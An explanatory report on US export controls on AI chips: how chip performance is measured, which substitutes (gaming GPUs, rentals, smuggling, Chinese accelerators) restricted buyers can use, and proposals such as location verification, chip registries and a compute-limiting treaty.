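# Controls on AI Chips and the Shift to Unregulated Hardware

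## AI hardware, how it is measured, and what buyers can switch to

Export controls on artificial intelligence (AI) chips are government rules on who may buy the processors that train and run AI models. The United States has applied them to advanced AI chips bound for China since October 2022 and tightened them in 2023. In April 2025 it extended them to the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had made for the Chinese market, then partly relaxed the rules later that year. Some proposals would also cover renting chips over a network.

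Controls on AI chips leave much hardware unregulated, including gaming cards, older chips and chips from Chinese makers, all of which can run AI models. Smugglers also bring in some of the restricted chips. If a buyer who loses legal access to the best hardware turns to any of these, the restriction removes less computing power (or "compute", which also refers to the hardware that supplies it) than the number of blocked sales suggests. How much less depends first on whether the other hardware can do the same work, and then on law and prices.

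### What training and running a model require

A modern AI model is a very large collection of numbers, called parameters. Training adjusts those numbers repeatedly until the model's output is good. Inference, or running the finished model, uses them to turn a question into an answer. Both consist mostly of multiplying big grids of numbers together. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues explain in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026) that graphics processors (GPUs), first designed for drawing images and games, suit this work far better than an ordinary computer's main processor because they do thousands of those multiplications at once. A chip that specializes in this work is called an AI accelerator. Its usefulness depends on its arithmetic speed, memory size, memory speed, and links to other chips.

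Arithmetic speed matters most in training. The European Union's AI Act puts extra duties on models trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> arithmetic operations. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) discusses this threshold, which the largest training runs now far exceed. Nvidia's H100, the field's standard chip for comparisons, performs about 989 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers. At that speed, 10<sup>25</sup> operations would take one H100 about 320 years, or 10,000 of them about 12 days. In practice the training would take considerably longer, because no large run keeps its chips at their rated peak.

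A chip's memory limits the size of the model it can hold. Wing VC's *Why the Best GPU Doesn't Always Win*, an investor's analysis, gives the example of Llama 3.1 405B, a model with 405 billion parameters that anyone can download. At 16 bits per parameter, the model takes up about 1,053 gigabytes (GB) with overhead, while a server with eight H100s holds 640 GB. The server's owner has to split the model across more machines or store each parameter with fewer bits, which loses some accuracy.

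Hardware is also measured by its memory bandwidth, the speed at which numbers travel from memory to the arithmetic units. A language model writes its answer in small pieces, each a word or part of one, and the hardware has to read the model's parameters again for each piece. *Memory bandwidth constraints imply economies of scale in AI inference* gives the example of a model that fills 1.6 terabytes (TB), spread over 20 H100s. For each piece, the arithmetic takes about 0.05 milliseconds and the reading takes 27. (The essay assumes a somewhat faster H100 than Nvidia's own figures support; with Nvidia's figures, the arithmetic takes 0.08 milliseconds.) The arithmetic units therefore sit idle more than 99% of the time. Operators reduce this idle time by serving many users at once, so that they all share each reading of the parameters, which favors large shared installations over single-user machines.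 Nvidia's H200 is an H100 with more and faster memory but no extra arithmetic capacity, and according to Wing VC it runs one 70-billion-parameter model up to 1.9 times as fast as the H100.

The speed of the links between chips matters once a job is too large for one chip. In training, thousands of chips have to exchange results constantly, and a slow connection leaves all of them waiting. According to Nvidia's H100 datasheet, the company's own link, NVLink, carries 900 GB a second, compared with 128 GB a second for PCIe, the standard slot in ordinary computers.

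### Data-center GPUs and consumer GPUs

The H100 is a data-center GPU, while the RTX 5090 is a consumer GPU that Nvidia sells for gaming and desktop work. Both can run AI models. The RTX 5090 has about 42% of the H100's raw arithmetic speed, a smaller gap than their prices suggest. It has 32 GB of memory, compared with the H100's 80 GB, and reads it at roughly 1.8 TB a second, compared with 3.35 TB a second. Del Sozzo and colleagues describe the high-bandwidth memory (HBM) in data-center chips as having a very wide connection to the processor, whereas desktop cards use GDDR, a cheaper and slower graphics memory.

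The RTX 5090 lags the H100 most in the speed of its links to other GPUs. It has no NVLink, so it exchanges data with them over PCIe, at about a seventh of the H100's speed.

Price, however, favors gaming cards. *What you need to know about AI chips*, an overview by the research group Epoch AI, puts the H100's release price at $34,000, while Nvidia launched the RTX 5090 at $1,999. Per unit of rated arithmetic, the gaming card cost about one-seventh as much. Buyers who can accept the limits of its memory and links therefore have a reason to choose it even without export controls, which makes it harder to tell whether sales of gaming cards are a response to the rules.

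### Why governments act on hardware

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) gives four reasons why computing power is a practical target for regulation. Large-scale AI work is detectable because it often takes thousands of specialized chips in a building that uses a lot of power. Chips are excludable because they are physical objects that a seller can withhold, whereas data, algorithms and finished models are much harder to keep from people. Computing power is quantifiable, so a regulator can set a numerical limit and check it. Finally, the supply chain depends on a few companies. According to Epoch AI, TSMC fabricates nearly all leading AI chips, mainly in Taiwan; SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory; and only the Dutch firm ASML makes the machines that print the finest features onto silicon.

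All this applies much better to data-center GPUs than to gaming cards. Shops sell gaming cards to the public, and a few of them under a desk give off no signal that an inspector could detect. Ansari points out that cloud companies' billing records already show how many chip-hours each customer uses, but that these records don't cover hardware that users buy and run themselves. Only the point about the narrow supply chain applies fully to gaming cards, because Nvidia designs both kinds of chip and depends on outside factories to make them.

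Ansari also expects controls on AI hardware to become less effective over time. More efficient algorithms reduce the hardware needed for a given result, developers are learning to train one model across several sites, and chip manufacturing will become less concentrated. The governance tools that Ansari surveys would take years to build into chips.

### Total processing performance

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the agency in the US Commerce Department that writes and enforces export controls, needs a figure that sorts chips into those that require a license and those that do not. Its main one is total processing performance (TPP):

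TPP = peak trillions of operations per second × bit length of the operation

TPP multiplies speed by bit length because halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed. Without this adjustment, a maker could make a chip look slower or faster by choosing which format to report. Nvidia's datasheet for the A100, a chip from 2020, lists 312 trillion operations per second at 16 bits and 624 trillion at 8 bits, and both give a TPP of 4,992. When the products differ between formats, the highest one counts.

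Advertised speeds also need to be corrected for structured sparsity. Recent Nvidia chips can skip part of the arithmetic when at least two of every four neighboring values are zero, which doubles their theoretical speed, but most real work does not have that pattern. Qualcomm (2025), which designs phone and computer chips, quotes its own products without the doubling (the "dense" figure) because it considers this more realistic. TPP also uses the dense figure. Nvidia's H100 datasheet lists 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, with an asterisk for sparsity, so the dense figure is half that, about 989 trillion, and the TPP is about 15,800.

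Nvidia advertises its gaming cards in "AI TOPS", trillions of operations per second with sparsity, but the RTX 4090's figure is for 8-bit numbers and the RTX 5090's is for 4-bit numbers, so the two can't be compared directly. The 5090's advertised figure is about two and a half times the 4090's, while its TPP is about 27% higher.

| Chip | Advertised peak (sparse) | Dense peak | Bits | TPP | Share of an H100 |
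|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | 1,979 | 989 | 16 | about 15,800 | 1.00 |
| A100 | 624 | 312 | 16 | 4,992 | 0.32 |
| RTX 4090 | 1,321 | 660 | 8 | about 5,280 | 0.33 |
| RTX 5090 | 3,352 | 1,676 | 4 | about 6,700 | 0.42 |
| RTX 5090D | 2,375 | 1,188 | 4 | about 4,750 | 0.30 |

The last row is a card that Nvidia made for China, and its TPP is just under 4,800, one of the thresholds in the US rules. That seems unlikely to be a coincidence, especially since the earlier card for China, the RTX 4090D, has nearly the same TPP. HotHardware's *How NVIDIA Allegedly Plans To Dodge Blackwell AI Chip Export Restrictions* reports that the RTX 4090D kept the RTX 4090's clock speed but had 456 of the units that do AI arithmetic instead of 512. Scaling the RTX 4090's TPP down in proportion gives about 4,700.

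The RTX 5090D's drop from 3,352 to 2,375 AI TOPS is a 29% reduction, not the 70% that the same article reports. The writer seems to have mistaken the share that remained, about 71%, for the share that Nvidia removed. SlashGear's *Why The RTX 5090 Gaming GPU Is Banned In China* gives the same two figures and adds that the card kept all its general-purpose cores and its 32 GB of memory.

The Institute for Progress, a think tank in Washington, puts the H100 at almost ten times the export threshold. That figure fits the threshold of 1,600, which applies to chips with a lot of computing power for their size. The H100 is 3.3 times the other threshold, 4,800.

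TPP does not account for memory or links. Nvidia rates the H20 at about 148 trillion dense 16-bit operations a second, which gives it a TPP of about 2,400, or 15% of the H100's. But the H20 has more memory than the H100 (96 GB), and that memory is faster (4 TB a second). The H20 is a poor replacement for training, but a buyer loses far less than 85% of the H100's performance on inference, because most of the time is spent waiting for memory.

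### H100-equivalents

Estimating how much computing power a country or company holds means adding up different kinds of chips. The total is usually given in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would supply the same computing power. *AI Chip Sales Documentation* (You, Somala and Edelman, 2025) divides each chip's highest rated speed on numbers of 8 bits or more by the H100's. By this measure, Amazon's Trainium2 equals about two thirds of an H100. No 8-bit figure was public for Huawei's Ascend 910C, China's leading accelerator in 2025, so the paper doubles the 16-bit figure to get 1,500 to 1,600 trillion operations a second, a little under 0.8 of an H100.

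This measure converts rated speeds and leaves out the same things as TPP. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, built an index for Epoch AI that includes memory and the links between chips. Nexithon Technologies' *Inference Benchmarks Are Incomparable. Goodput Is the Fix* (2026) reports some of the results. Nvidia's GB300 does only 2.5 times as much 8-bit arithmetic as an H100, but Li estimates that it has about 25 times the capacity for agentic work, where a model carries out long tasks in many steps. Chips with much the same silicon each have about 1.9 times as much capacity when linked in groups of 72 as in groups of eight. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the whole installed stock's capacity for agentic work grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its capacity for 8-bit arithmetic grew 2.6-fold.

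Counting gaming cards in H100-equivalents can overstate or understate their performance. A hundred RTX 5090s count as 42 H100-equivalents. They would deliver less than that on a large training job, because the links between them are slower. They might deliver more on a small model that fits in one card's memory, since each card has about 53% of the H100's memory speed. Anyone who uses H100-equivalents to claim that gaming cards "replaced" a certain number of restricted chips therefore needs to state what the owners used the cards for.

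### What a restricted buyer can switch to

A buyer who cannot get the chip of choice has seven alternatives, and many buyers will combine them.

- Consumer GPUs, with the strengths and gaps above.
- Weaker data-center chips that remain on legal sale, such as the H20 in the periods when Washington has allowed it. Del Sozzo and colleagues put the performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips at 23.6 times, and estimate that later policy changes could shrink it to 3.54, so the penalty for taking this route depends heavily on where the government draws the line.
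- Rented chips, usually in a data center in another country. The customer gets the restricted hardware itself without owning any. This is one reason why Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* counts the compute that a company uses separately from the compute that it owns.
- Smuggled chips. These too are the restricted product, at a higher price and with legal risk for everyone in the chain.
- Chips from makers that US rules do not reach, or reach only through their suppliers. Huawei is the largest. Smaller Chinese firms are advancing as well: DIGITIMES's *Iluvatar CoreX Tiangai 300 tops Nvidia H200 in select AI inference tests* (2026) covers one whose new chip beat the H200, though on tests that the company itself selected and ran.
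- Older stock. Epoch AI found a median of 3.9 years between a leading chip's release and the publication of the last frontier model that developers trained on it. A buyer who stocked up before a restriction can stay in the race for some years.
- Software that needs less hardware. WEKA, a data-storage company, and the cloud provider Nebius ran one eight-GPU server on real coding sessions and, by keeping earlier context in shared storage so that the chips did not have to recompute it, got 3.7 times the output per GPU-hour, as Nexithon Technologies reports. WEKA sells such storage, and the gain will be smaller where sessions share less context. Epoch AI expects efficiency gains to let small, cheap models soon match today's best.

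How good these substitutes are depends on the buyer. Training a frontier model takes tens to hundreds of thousands of chips working as one machine. On paper, about 24,000 RTX 5090s are equivalent to 10,000 H100s, but they would have to exchange results over far slower connections. This buyer's serious options are renting chips, smuggling them on a large scale, buying Chinese accelerators, or using the chips it already has. Better software also helps, but it helps unrestricted rivals just as much.

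Someone who only wants to run a finished model is in a much easier position, provided the model is open-weight, meaning its developer lets others download the parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, a single RTX 5090 can hold a model of about 50 billion parameters and still have memory left for the computation. Llama 3.1 405B would take at least seven cards. The largest open-weight models now have a trillion parameters or more, which at 4 bits takes 500 GB, or sixteen cards before any overhead. At that size, lacking the memory and links of a data-center machine starts to be a problem even for this buyer.

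## Legal texts: the controls in force and the proposals to tighten them

US export rules sort AI chips by speed, the market their maker targets, destination and, since November 2026, who uses them over a network. Anything these criteria miss remains legal to sell, so they largely determine which substitutes a restricted buyer can legally use. Because they are purely export rules, none of them limits what someone in the United States may buy and run domestically. A few proposals would, though most are far from becoming law.

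### October 2022: speed and links

BIS released the first controls on October 7, 2022. A chip needed a license to be exported to China or Macau if it scored 4,800 or more on an early version of TPP and could exchange data with other chips at 600 GB a second or more. The RTX 4090, which went on sale that month, scored above 4,800 but was not covered because it had no fast link. The rule also didn't cover data-center chips with slower links, and Nvidia soon made some for the Chinese market.

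The rule also did not restrict renting access to chips. BIS had concluded in 2009, and confirmed in 2014, that supplying computing capacity over a network is not an export, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), a client alert from the law firm Wiley Rein. A Chinese company could therefore rent chips in Singapore that it could not import, and this remained legal for four more years.

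The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) expected buyers to adapt. It answered public comments on the first rule a year later, in *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). Some companies had asked for more warning, but BIS replied that six months' notice would have given Chinese buyers time to stockpile chipmaking machines and supercomputer parts. Another commenter said the controls had helped China's own materials suppliers. BIS accepted that Chinese firms might try to fill the gaps, and said it had aimed the controls at items that China needed but did not make itself.

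### October 2023: density and the data-center test

The 2023 rule dropped the condition about links, which brought in the slower-linked chips that Nvidia had been selling. It kept the TPP threshold of 4,800 and added a second measure, performance density, which is a chip's TPP divided by its area in square millimeters. Density matters because a buyer can put many small chips together to match one large chip. The rule has two tiers:

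- The upper tier covers chips with a TPP of at least 4,800, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density of at least 5.92.
- The lower tier covers chips with a TPP from 2,400 up to 4,800 and a density from 1.6 up to 5.92, and chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 and a density from 3.2 up to 5.92.

On their own, these limits would have covered many ordinary gaming cards, which have high computing performance for their area. BIS therefore exempted any chip with a TPP below 4,800 that its maker has not "designed or marketed for use in datacenters". Gaming cards at or above 4,800 remain in the upper tier but qualify for a license exception called Notified Advanced Computing (NAC). The table applies the rule to shipments to China, using densities calculated from the chips' published areas.

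| Chip | TPP | Density | Data-center product | Treatment under the 2023 rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| H100 | about 15,800 | 19 | Yes | License needed, with a presumption of denial |
| H20 | about 2,370 | 2.9 | Yes | Not controlled |
| RTX 5090 | about 6,700 | 8.9 | No | License exception, with notice to BIS |
| RTX 5090D | about 4,750 | 6.3 | No | Not controlled |
| RTX 5090D, if Nvidia marketed it for data centers | about 4,750 | 6.3 | Yes | License needed, with a presumption of denial |

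The last two rows describe the same chip. Its density is above 5.92, so only the way Nvidia designs and markets the card keeps it out of the upper tier. The H20 stayed outside the rule by a much smaller margin. Its TPP is about 2,370, and at its density the lower tier starts at 2,400.

To use the license exception for a card such as the RTX 5090, an exporter needs a written purchase order and must notify BIS before the first shipment. BIS and other agencies then have 25 days to object. The exception does not cover military users or override the separate rules on particular end uses and end users, which include the Entity List, the US list of restricted foreign companies. RTX 5090 sales to China are therefore allowed in principle, but BIS can block any of them. Nvidia has avoided this process by making cards for China that score below 4,800.

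Both the exemption and the exception depend on what the maker designed the card for, not on how the buyer uses it. The notice requirement also doesn't cover resales within China, so an owner there can sell an RTX 5090 to another Chinese company without telling BIS, although the ban on military users still applies. The regulator therefore sees little difference between a gaming shop's customer and an AI company filling a server hall.

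The 2023 rule also extended the license requirement from China and Macau to several dozen other countries, because BIS feared that chips would pass through them on the way to China. BIS said it would generally approve applications for most of these countries, but it presumes denial if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. That group lists the countries under a US arms embargo, including China. This stopped a Chinese company from importing H100s through a foreign subsidiary, but the company could still rent them from somebody else.

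### The AI Diffusion Rule and the shift to memory speed

In January 2025, in the last days of the Biden administration, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), which would have required a license to export advanced chips almost anywhere in the world. It would also have required a license to export the unpublished parameters of the most advanced models. Companies from the United States and 18 allied countries had the easiest terms. According to Trade Compliance Resource Hub's *U.S. Tightens Controls on Advanced Computing Chips and Global AI Diffusion* (2025), these companies could get a "universal" approval to build data centers in many countries, while companies from most other places had to get approval country by country.

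This rule counted computing power by customer and by country as well as by chip. Most countries outside the allied group would each have been limited to 790 million TPP through 2027, or about 50,000 H100s. A separate exception let a single customer import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. According to JD Supra, a legal news service, the exporter had to notify BIS in advance of any shipment of 3.2 million TPP or more, about 200 H100s. The rule kept the notice system for gaming cards exported to China and placed no limit on what people in the United States could own.

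BIS never enforced the rule. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would replace it and formally repealed it in November 2026. The law firm Morrison Foerster's alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that two parts survived: a license exception for chip manufacturing, and the worldwide reach of US rules over foreign-made chips that depend on US technology.

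In April 2025 the government restricted the H20 by writing to Nvidia directly instead of publishing a rule. Nvidia told its investors that it now needed a license for the H20 and for any chip that matched the H20's memory bandwidth, its link speed or a combination of the two. This was the first time the controls covered a chip because of its memory, the feature that makes it good at inference.

This change may have affected gaming cards too. The Financial Times reported that month that Intel had told Chinese customers it would need a license for chips with a memory bandwidth of 1,400 GB a second or more. If the same limit applied to Nvidia, it would have covered the RTX 5090D, which has a bandwidth of about 1,800 GB a second, even though the card passed the 2023 test. Nvidia's next version for China had a bandwidth of about 1,340 GB a second. The letters are not public, so the inference that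 the limit applied to Nvidia is based mostly on that redesign.

### January 2026: selling the H200 under conditions

By the start of 2026 the administration had decided to let some much better chips into China. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced the presumption of denial with case-by-case review for chips below a TPP of 21,000 and a memory bandwidth of 6,500 GB a second. Nvidia's H200, with a TPP of about 15,800 and a bandwidth of about 4,800 GB a second, is well below both limits. AMD's MI325X, the rule's other example, is just below the TPP limit at about 20,900.

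The exporter has to meet many conditions. The chip must already be on sale in the United States, and sales to China must not delay any US order or use up factory capacity that would have served US customers. Total shipments to China and Macau cannot exceed half the number shipped to customers in the United States. An independent US laboratory has to test samples from each shipment before it leaves the country. The buyer has to screen its own customers, and the applicant has to list any remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.

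The quota is a share of US sales, so it grows as they grow. If Nvidia had shipped 400,000 H200s in the United States, BIS could license up to 200,000 for China. BIS may approve fewer, and Beijing may not let Chinese companies buy them.

The rule also treats Chinese companies differently depending on where their machines are. A company can apply for H200s for a data center in China and get case-by-case review. The presumption of denial still applies if it wants the same chips for its own data center in Malaysia, or if somebody re-exports them to China from a third country. BIS seems to have wanted sales it could inspect in the United States before shipping. Until November, Chinese companies could therefore put H200s in China with a license, or rent better chips abroad without one.

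### November 2026: renting and the 12,000,000 TPP line

The rule that took effect on November 19, 2026 closed much of the rental route. The Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote it, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026). "Super Intelligence" is the administration's official term for AI. Exporters now need a license for a covered chip if they know it will go to a data center that supplies "significant" computing power to companies based in China or another D:5 country, or to their subsidiaries. BIS reviews these applications case by case.

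Morrison Foerster give the definition of "significant": more than 12,000,000 TPP in total. With an H100 at 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, the line works out as follows:

12,000,000 ÷ (989 × 16) = 12,000,000 ÷ 15,824 ≈ 758 H100s

The threshold is equivalent to 758 H100s, or about 95 servers with eight chips each. It is also equivalent to 758 H200s, which have the same TPP, or roughly 333 of the newer B200s, which have about 36,000 TPP each. Because TPP doesn't measure memory, and the H200 has more of it, 758 H200s have much more inference capacity than 758 H100s.

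The limit is fairly strict for training. At their rated peak, 758 H100s would need about 154 days to perform 10<sup>25</sup> operations, the EU's threshold for extra obligations. At 40% of peak, a more realistic rate, they would need more than a year. A company could use that many chips to fine-tune existing models or train mid-sized ones, but it could not keep up with developers who use tens of thousands.

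For inference, however, even a trillion-parameter model fits in a single eight-chip server at 4 bits per parameter, so 758 H100s could run 94 copies of it, each serving many users at once. A Chinese AI company with a modest number of foreign customers might never need more chips than that in one place.

The threshold applies to a single data center or to a group of "linked" ones, meaning sites that operators have networked to share work and data as a unit. Unlinked sites count separately. This hardly weakens the rule for training, because chips that train one model together have to be connected, which makes their sites linked. But copies of a finished model don't need to communicate with each other, so a company could run them at several unlinked sites and stay below the threshold at each. BIS is taking comments until January 19, 2027, and Morrison Foerster singles out the threshold and the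 method of adding up sites as points that companies should raise.

Commercial recommender systems, such as the software that picks products for an online shop, need no license at any size. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) justifies this on the grounds that they do not pose the same threat to national security. The exemption could be hard to police, since shops and social networks run recommenders on the same chips that can run language models.

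The new rule can also apply to gaming cards, because it covers chips in both tiers of the 2023 rule and the RTX 5090 is in the upper tier. About 1,790 of these cards add up to 12,000,000 TPP. The NAC exception would probably not help an exporter, because its 2023 wording makes it subject to end-use restrictions such as this one. The RTX 5090D is outside both tiers, so a foreign data center using only those cards could apparently serve Chinese customers at any scale.

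The license requirement also continues after the first sale. If a data center in Japan buys chips for local customers and later rents more than 12,000,000 TPP of them to a Chinese company, whoever makes that change needs a license. Data centers that were already above that threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a license or "face future export restrictions". A company that installs chips and uses them itself supplies no remote access, so the rule doesn't apply to private machines unless their owner is, or works for, a company from one of the listed countries.

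The same rule added a license requirement for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk that the chips will end up in China. US-headquartered companies do not need the license, but their suppliers have to report the shipments. BIS also threatened import restrictions and harsher export rules against countries that tolerate evasion. It made it harder for chip designers in some countries to show foreign factories that their designs fall outside the controls, which affects companies trying to have Chinese-designed AI chips made abroad.

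### Whether to keep exempting gaming cards

The exemption for gaming cards has survived all of these changes. In *Are Consumer GPUs a Problem for US Export Controls?*, the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), a think tank, advised BIS to keep the exemption for now. The researchers found that Chinese users probably already ran small and moderate AI jobs on gaming cards and could legally collect many more, but they had seen no technical definition that a chip designer could not work around. They wanted BIS to watch where the cards go, refuse the license exception for future cards that suit large AI jobs, and eventually replace the marketing test with a technical one.

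The record so far supports the worry about workarounds. The 2022 rule used a purely technical test, and within weeks Nvidia responded with chips that had slower links. After BIS changed the thresholds in 2023, Nvidia made the H20, which fell about 1% below the new ones. There is no obvious reason a technical test for gaming cards would work better. With the marketing test, at least, a company can't sell thousands of chips to data centers without somebody noticing how it advertises them.

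Cost is another argument for the exemption, most clearly in proposals to build controls into the hardware itself. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie et al., 2025) proposes that AI accelerators carry a second processor that monitors how the chip is used, inside a casing that reveals or resists tampering. It leaves out consumer GPUs because of the expense. If the parts cost $200, a hypothetical figure, they would add 0.6% to the price of a $34,000 H100 but 10% to the price of a $1,999 RTX 5090, and nearly all the people paying that 10% would be gamers.

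A licensing office also has limited time. IAPS describes BIS as understaffed and reliant on outdated tools, with a budget of $191 million when its study appeared. BIS expected its H200 rule to bring in about 100 more license applications a year. Requiring a license for every shipment of gaming cards to China would bring in far more applications, from many more sellers.

One argument for a technical test is that a marketing label doesn't change what a chip can do. How useful a gaming card is in a data center depends on its memory and links. Nvidia's driver license already forbids using gaming cards there, but IAPS cite reports of Chinese workshops refitting them with more memory and a shape that suits servers. Relying on the label also gives chipmakers a reason to improve their gaming cards for AI work if those are the only products they can sell in China. IAPS point out that chipmakers have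 so far had the opposite incentive, since gaming cards that were good at AI work would compete with their own expensive data-center chips.

A better technical test could use the measures that TPP leaves out. A test that covered only chips with fast memory, a lot of memory and fast links would exclude today's gaming cards but catch a future card that had all three, however its maker advertised it. The H200 rule already limits memory bandwidth and requires laboratories to verify it, so BIS has begun to collect the information such a test would need. In 2023, BIS also asked the public how it could narrow the exemption to chips that raise no concern about large-scale training.

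Which side is right depends a lot on what the controls are meant to prevent. The exemption does little at present to undermine efforts to slow the training of frontier models, because gaming cards work together poorly in large numbers. It matters more if the aim is to limit how much AI China can run, and no test based on links would fix this, because a card with slow links can still run a model that fits in its memory. BIS named training as its concern when it wrote the exemption, but its newer rules also mention running models, which somewhat weakens the original reasoning for the exemption.

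### Three bills in the defense act

Congress may soon write part of this into law. The annual defense bill, the US House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), came out on December 8, 2026. The Business Times' *New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing* (2026) reports that the bill contains the AI OVERWATCH Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act, and that Congress was on track to pass it within days. Nvidia and the White House had persuaded lawmakers to remove a related measure, the GAIN AI Act, from the previous year's defense bill. A hearing changed lawmakers' position this year, when members of both parties questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about a customer whom US prosecutors are investigating over smuggling.

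The AI OVERWATCH Act would forbid sales of the most advanced AI chips to China and other "countries of concern" for 18 months. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) describes the version added to the Senate's defense bill in July. Before licensing a sale of weaker chips, the Commerce Department would have to certify to Congress that the sale would not reduce US supply or give unauthorized users remote access. Each export would need its own license. The House text would also give Congress power over advanced chip exports, according to *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026).

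Whether the act covers gaming cards depends on how it defines an advanced chip. Reports refer to "Blackwell" chips, an Nvidia generation that includes the RTX 5090. But the RTX 5090 has less than a fifth of the B200's TPP, so a definition based on performance could exclude it. If the definition instead followed BIS's upper tier, the ban on blanket approvals could end the license exception that now covers the RTX 5090, while the RTX 5090D would stay legal. The act would not affect machines that people already own, because they are not exports.

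The bill would also make the Commerce Department require licenses for remote access to AI chips. BIS did much of that by rule in November, but a later administration could withdraw that rule as easily as this one withdrew the AI Diffusion Rule, while only Congress could repeal a statute. Passing the bill would also settle any argument about whether BIS can regulate remote access, which its own lawyers described for years as outside its rules.

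The MATCH Act would press US allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China. Chris McGuire, a former White House official quoted by Shepardson and Freifeld, said that negotiators had softened the act but that it would still block several important tools that China can buy today. The act does not regulate finished chips, including gaming cards, but it could limit the supply of Chinese accelerators, the one substitute that rules on Nvidia's products cannot restrict.

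### Checking where chips are

The Chip Security Act would require companies to keep track of the chips they export. Under the version that Senator Tom Cotton introduced in May 2025, advanced chips would need a way to verify their location before export, and exporters would have to tell BIS if they learned that a chip had been diverted. That version covered whole export categories, whether or not a chip was meant for data centers, so it included the RTX 5090. It did not cover the RTX 5090D or any card that stayed in the United States.

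Most proposals for checking a chip's location rely on the speed of light. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, and the chip signs a reply with a secret key built into it. Light travels about 200 km per millisecond in optical fiber. If the reply arrives within 5 milliseconds, the message and reply can have traveled at most 1,000 km in total, so the chip is no more than about 500 km away. A chip that answers a server in Singapore that quickly cannot be in China, whose nearest point is nearly 2,000 km away. Network delays can make a chip look farther away than it is, but never closer.

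Brass and Aarne (2024) argued in *Location Verification for AI Chips* that chips' locations could be verified using features that leading chips already had. The estimates are imprecise because cables do not run straight and networks are slow, but a rough estimate is enough to tell Malaysia from China. By December 2025, Nvidia had built software that lets data-center operators check where their GPUs are, which removed much of the doubt about technical feasibility.

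The remaining dispute is over whether to make location checks compulsory. Nvidia's software is optional for the customer, and a smuggler would not opt in. In August 2025 the company published a statement against building "kill switches" and backdoors into chips, arguing that hackers would find and use them. A location check need not be able to disable a chip, so that objection applies more to stronger proposals. But Chinese officials had already summoned Nvidia over suspected tracking features in the H20, and a mandate would give Chinese buyers another reason to prefer domestic chips, which is the kind of substitution the controls are supposed to avoid.

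Even a perfect location check would show only where a chip is, not who is using it, so it would not have detected a Chinese company renting chips in Malaysia. If a smuggled chip never connected to the internet, it would not respond to the check, and the exporter would know that something was wrong but not where the chip had gone. Extending the checks to gaming cards would also mean tracking equipment in millions of private homes, where many of the computers are switched off for most of the day.

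### Registries and chips with built-in limits

A registry would record who owns each AI chip, from the factory through every later sale. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* discusses an international registry of this kind and advises governments to leave out small-scale and consumer computing. Data-center chips are fairly easy to list because they come from a handful of factories and go to a few large customers. Shops sell gaming cards to individuals, who often resell them, so a list of those cards would be out of date almost immediately unless private sellers had to report every sale.

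Other proposals would build the limit into the chip. In one version, a chip works at full speed only while it holds a valid digital license, which its maker or a regulator must renew periodically. The guarantee processor that Petrie and colleagues propose is more flexible. It could, for instance, check that a training run stays below an agreed size without revealing the data or the model. Such controls would apply to a machine wherever it was and whoever owned it, including a company's own servers, which no billing record covers. But chips already in use would lack these controls, and so would gaming cards under the exemption that Petrie and colleagues favor.

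### A treaty that would count private machines

The most demanding proposal has a different goal, which is to stop anyone from building superintelligent AI too early. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher et al., 2025) contains a draft treaty for governments to adopt. Countries that joined would have to register every cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s and keep those chips in facilities that inspectors could monitor. The treaty would also ban training runs above 10<sup>24</sup> operations. A cluster of 16 H100s running at its rated peak would need about two years to perform that many.

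This threshold is 47 times lower than the one in the November rule. It applies to owners as well as renters, and it has no exemption for cards marketed to gamers. By TPP, 16 H100s equal about 38 RTX 5090s. A single gaming PC is far below the threshold, but a university laboratory or a small company could easily exceed it.

Thirty-seven RTX 5090s, just under the treaty's threshold, would cost about $74,000 at launch prices, compared with more than $540,000 for 16 H100s. They would draw around 21 kilowatts, about as much as three home chargers for electric cars. Inspectors looking for unusual power use would easily find a large data center but would have little chance of finding a cluster this small. The treaty would depend on sales records for gaming cards, which nobody keeps today, or on owners coming forward. Its supporters could reply that a hidden cluster of that size, with slow links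 between its cards, could not train a dangerous model by itself. That holds as long as hidden clusters cannot usefully work together and training does not come to require much less compute.

### State "right to compute" laws

Some US states have moved the other way. In April 2025 Montana became the first to pass a "right to compute" law, which protects people's freedom to own and use computing equipment for lawful purposes. The state government can restrict that freedom only if the restriction is demonstrably necessary and narrowly tailored to a compelling public interest. The law covers both data-center chips and gaming cards, which the federal rules treat differently. Lawmakers in New Hampshire and other states have proposed similar measures.

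Montana's law blocks a state or local rule such as a registry of clusters, unless the government can justify it to a court under a demanding standard. The law does not affect export controls, which are federal. A federal law or Senate-approved treaty would also override it, so Montana could not exempt its residents from a national registry.

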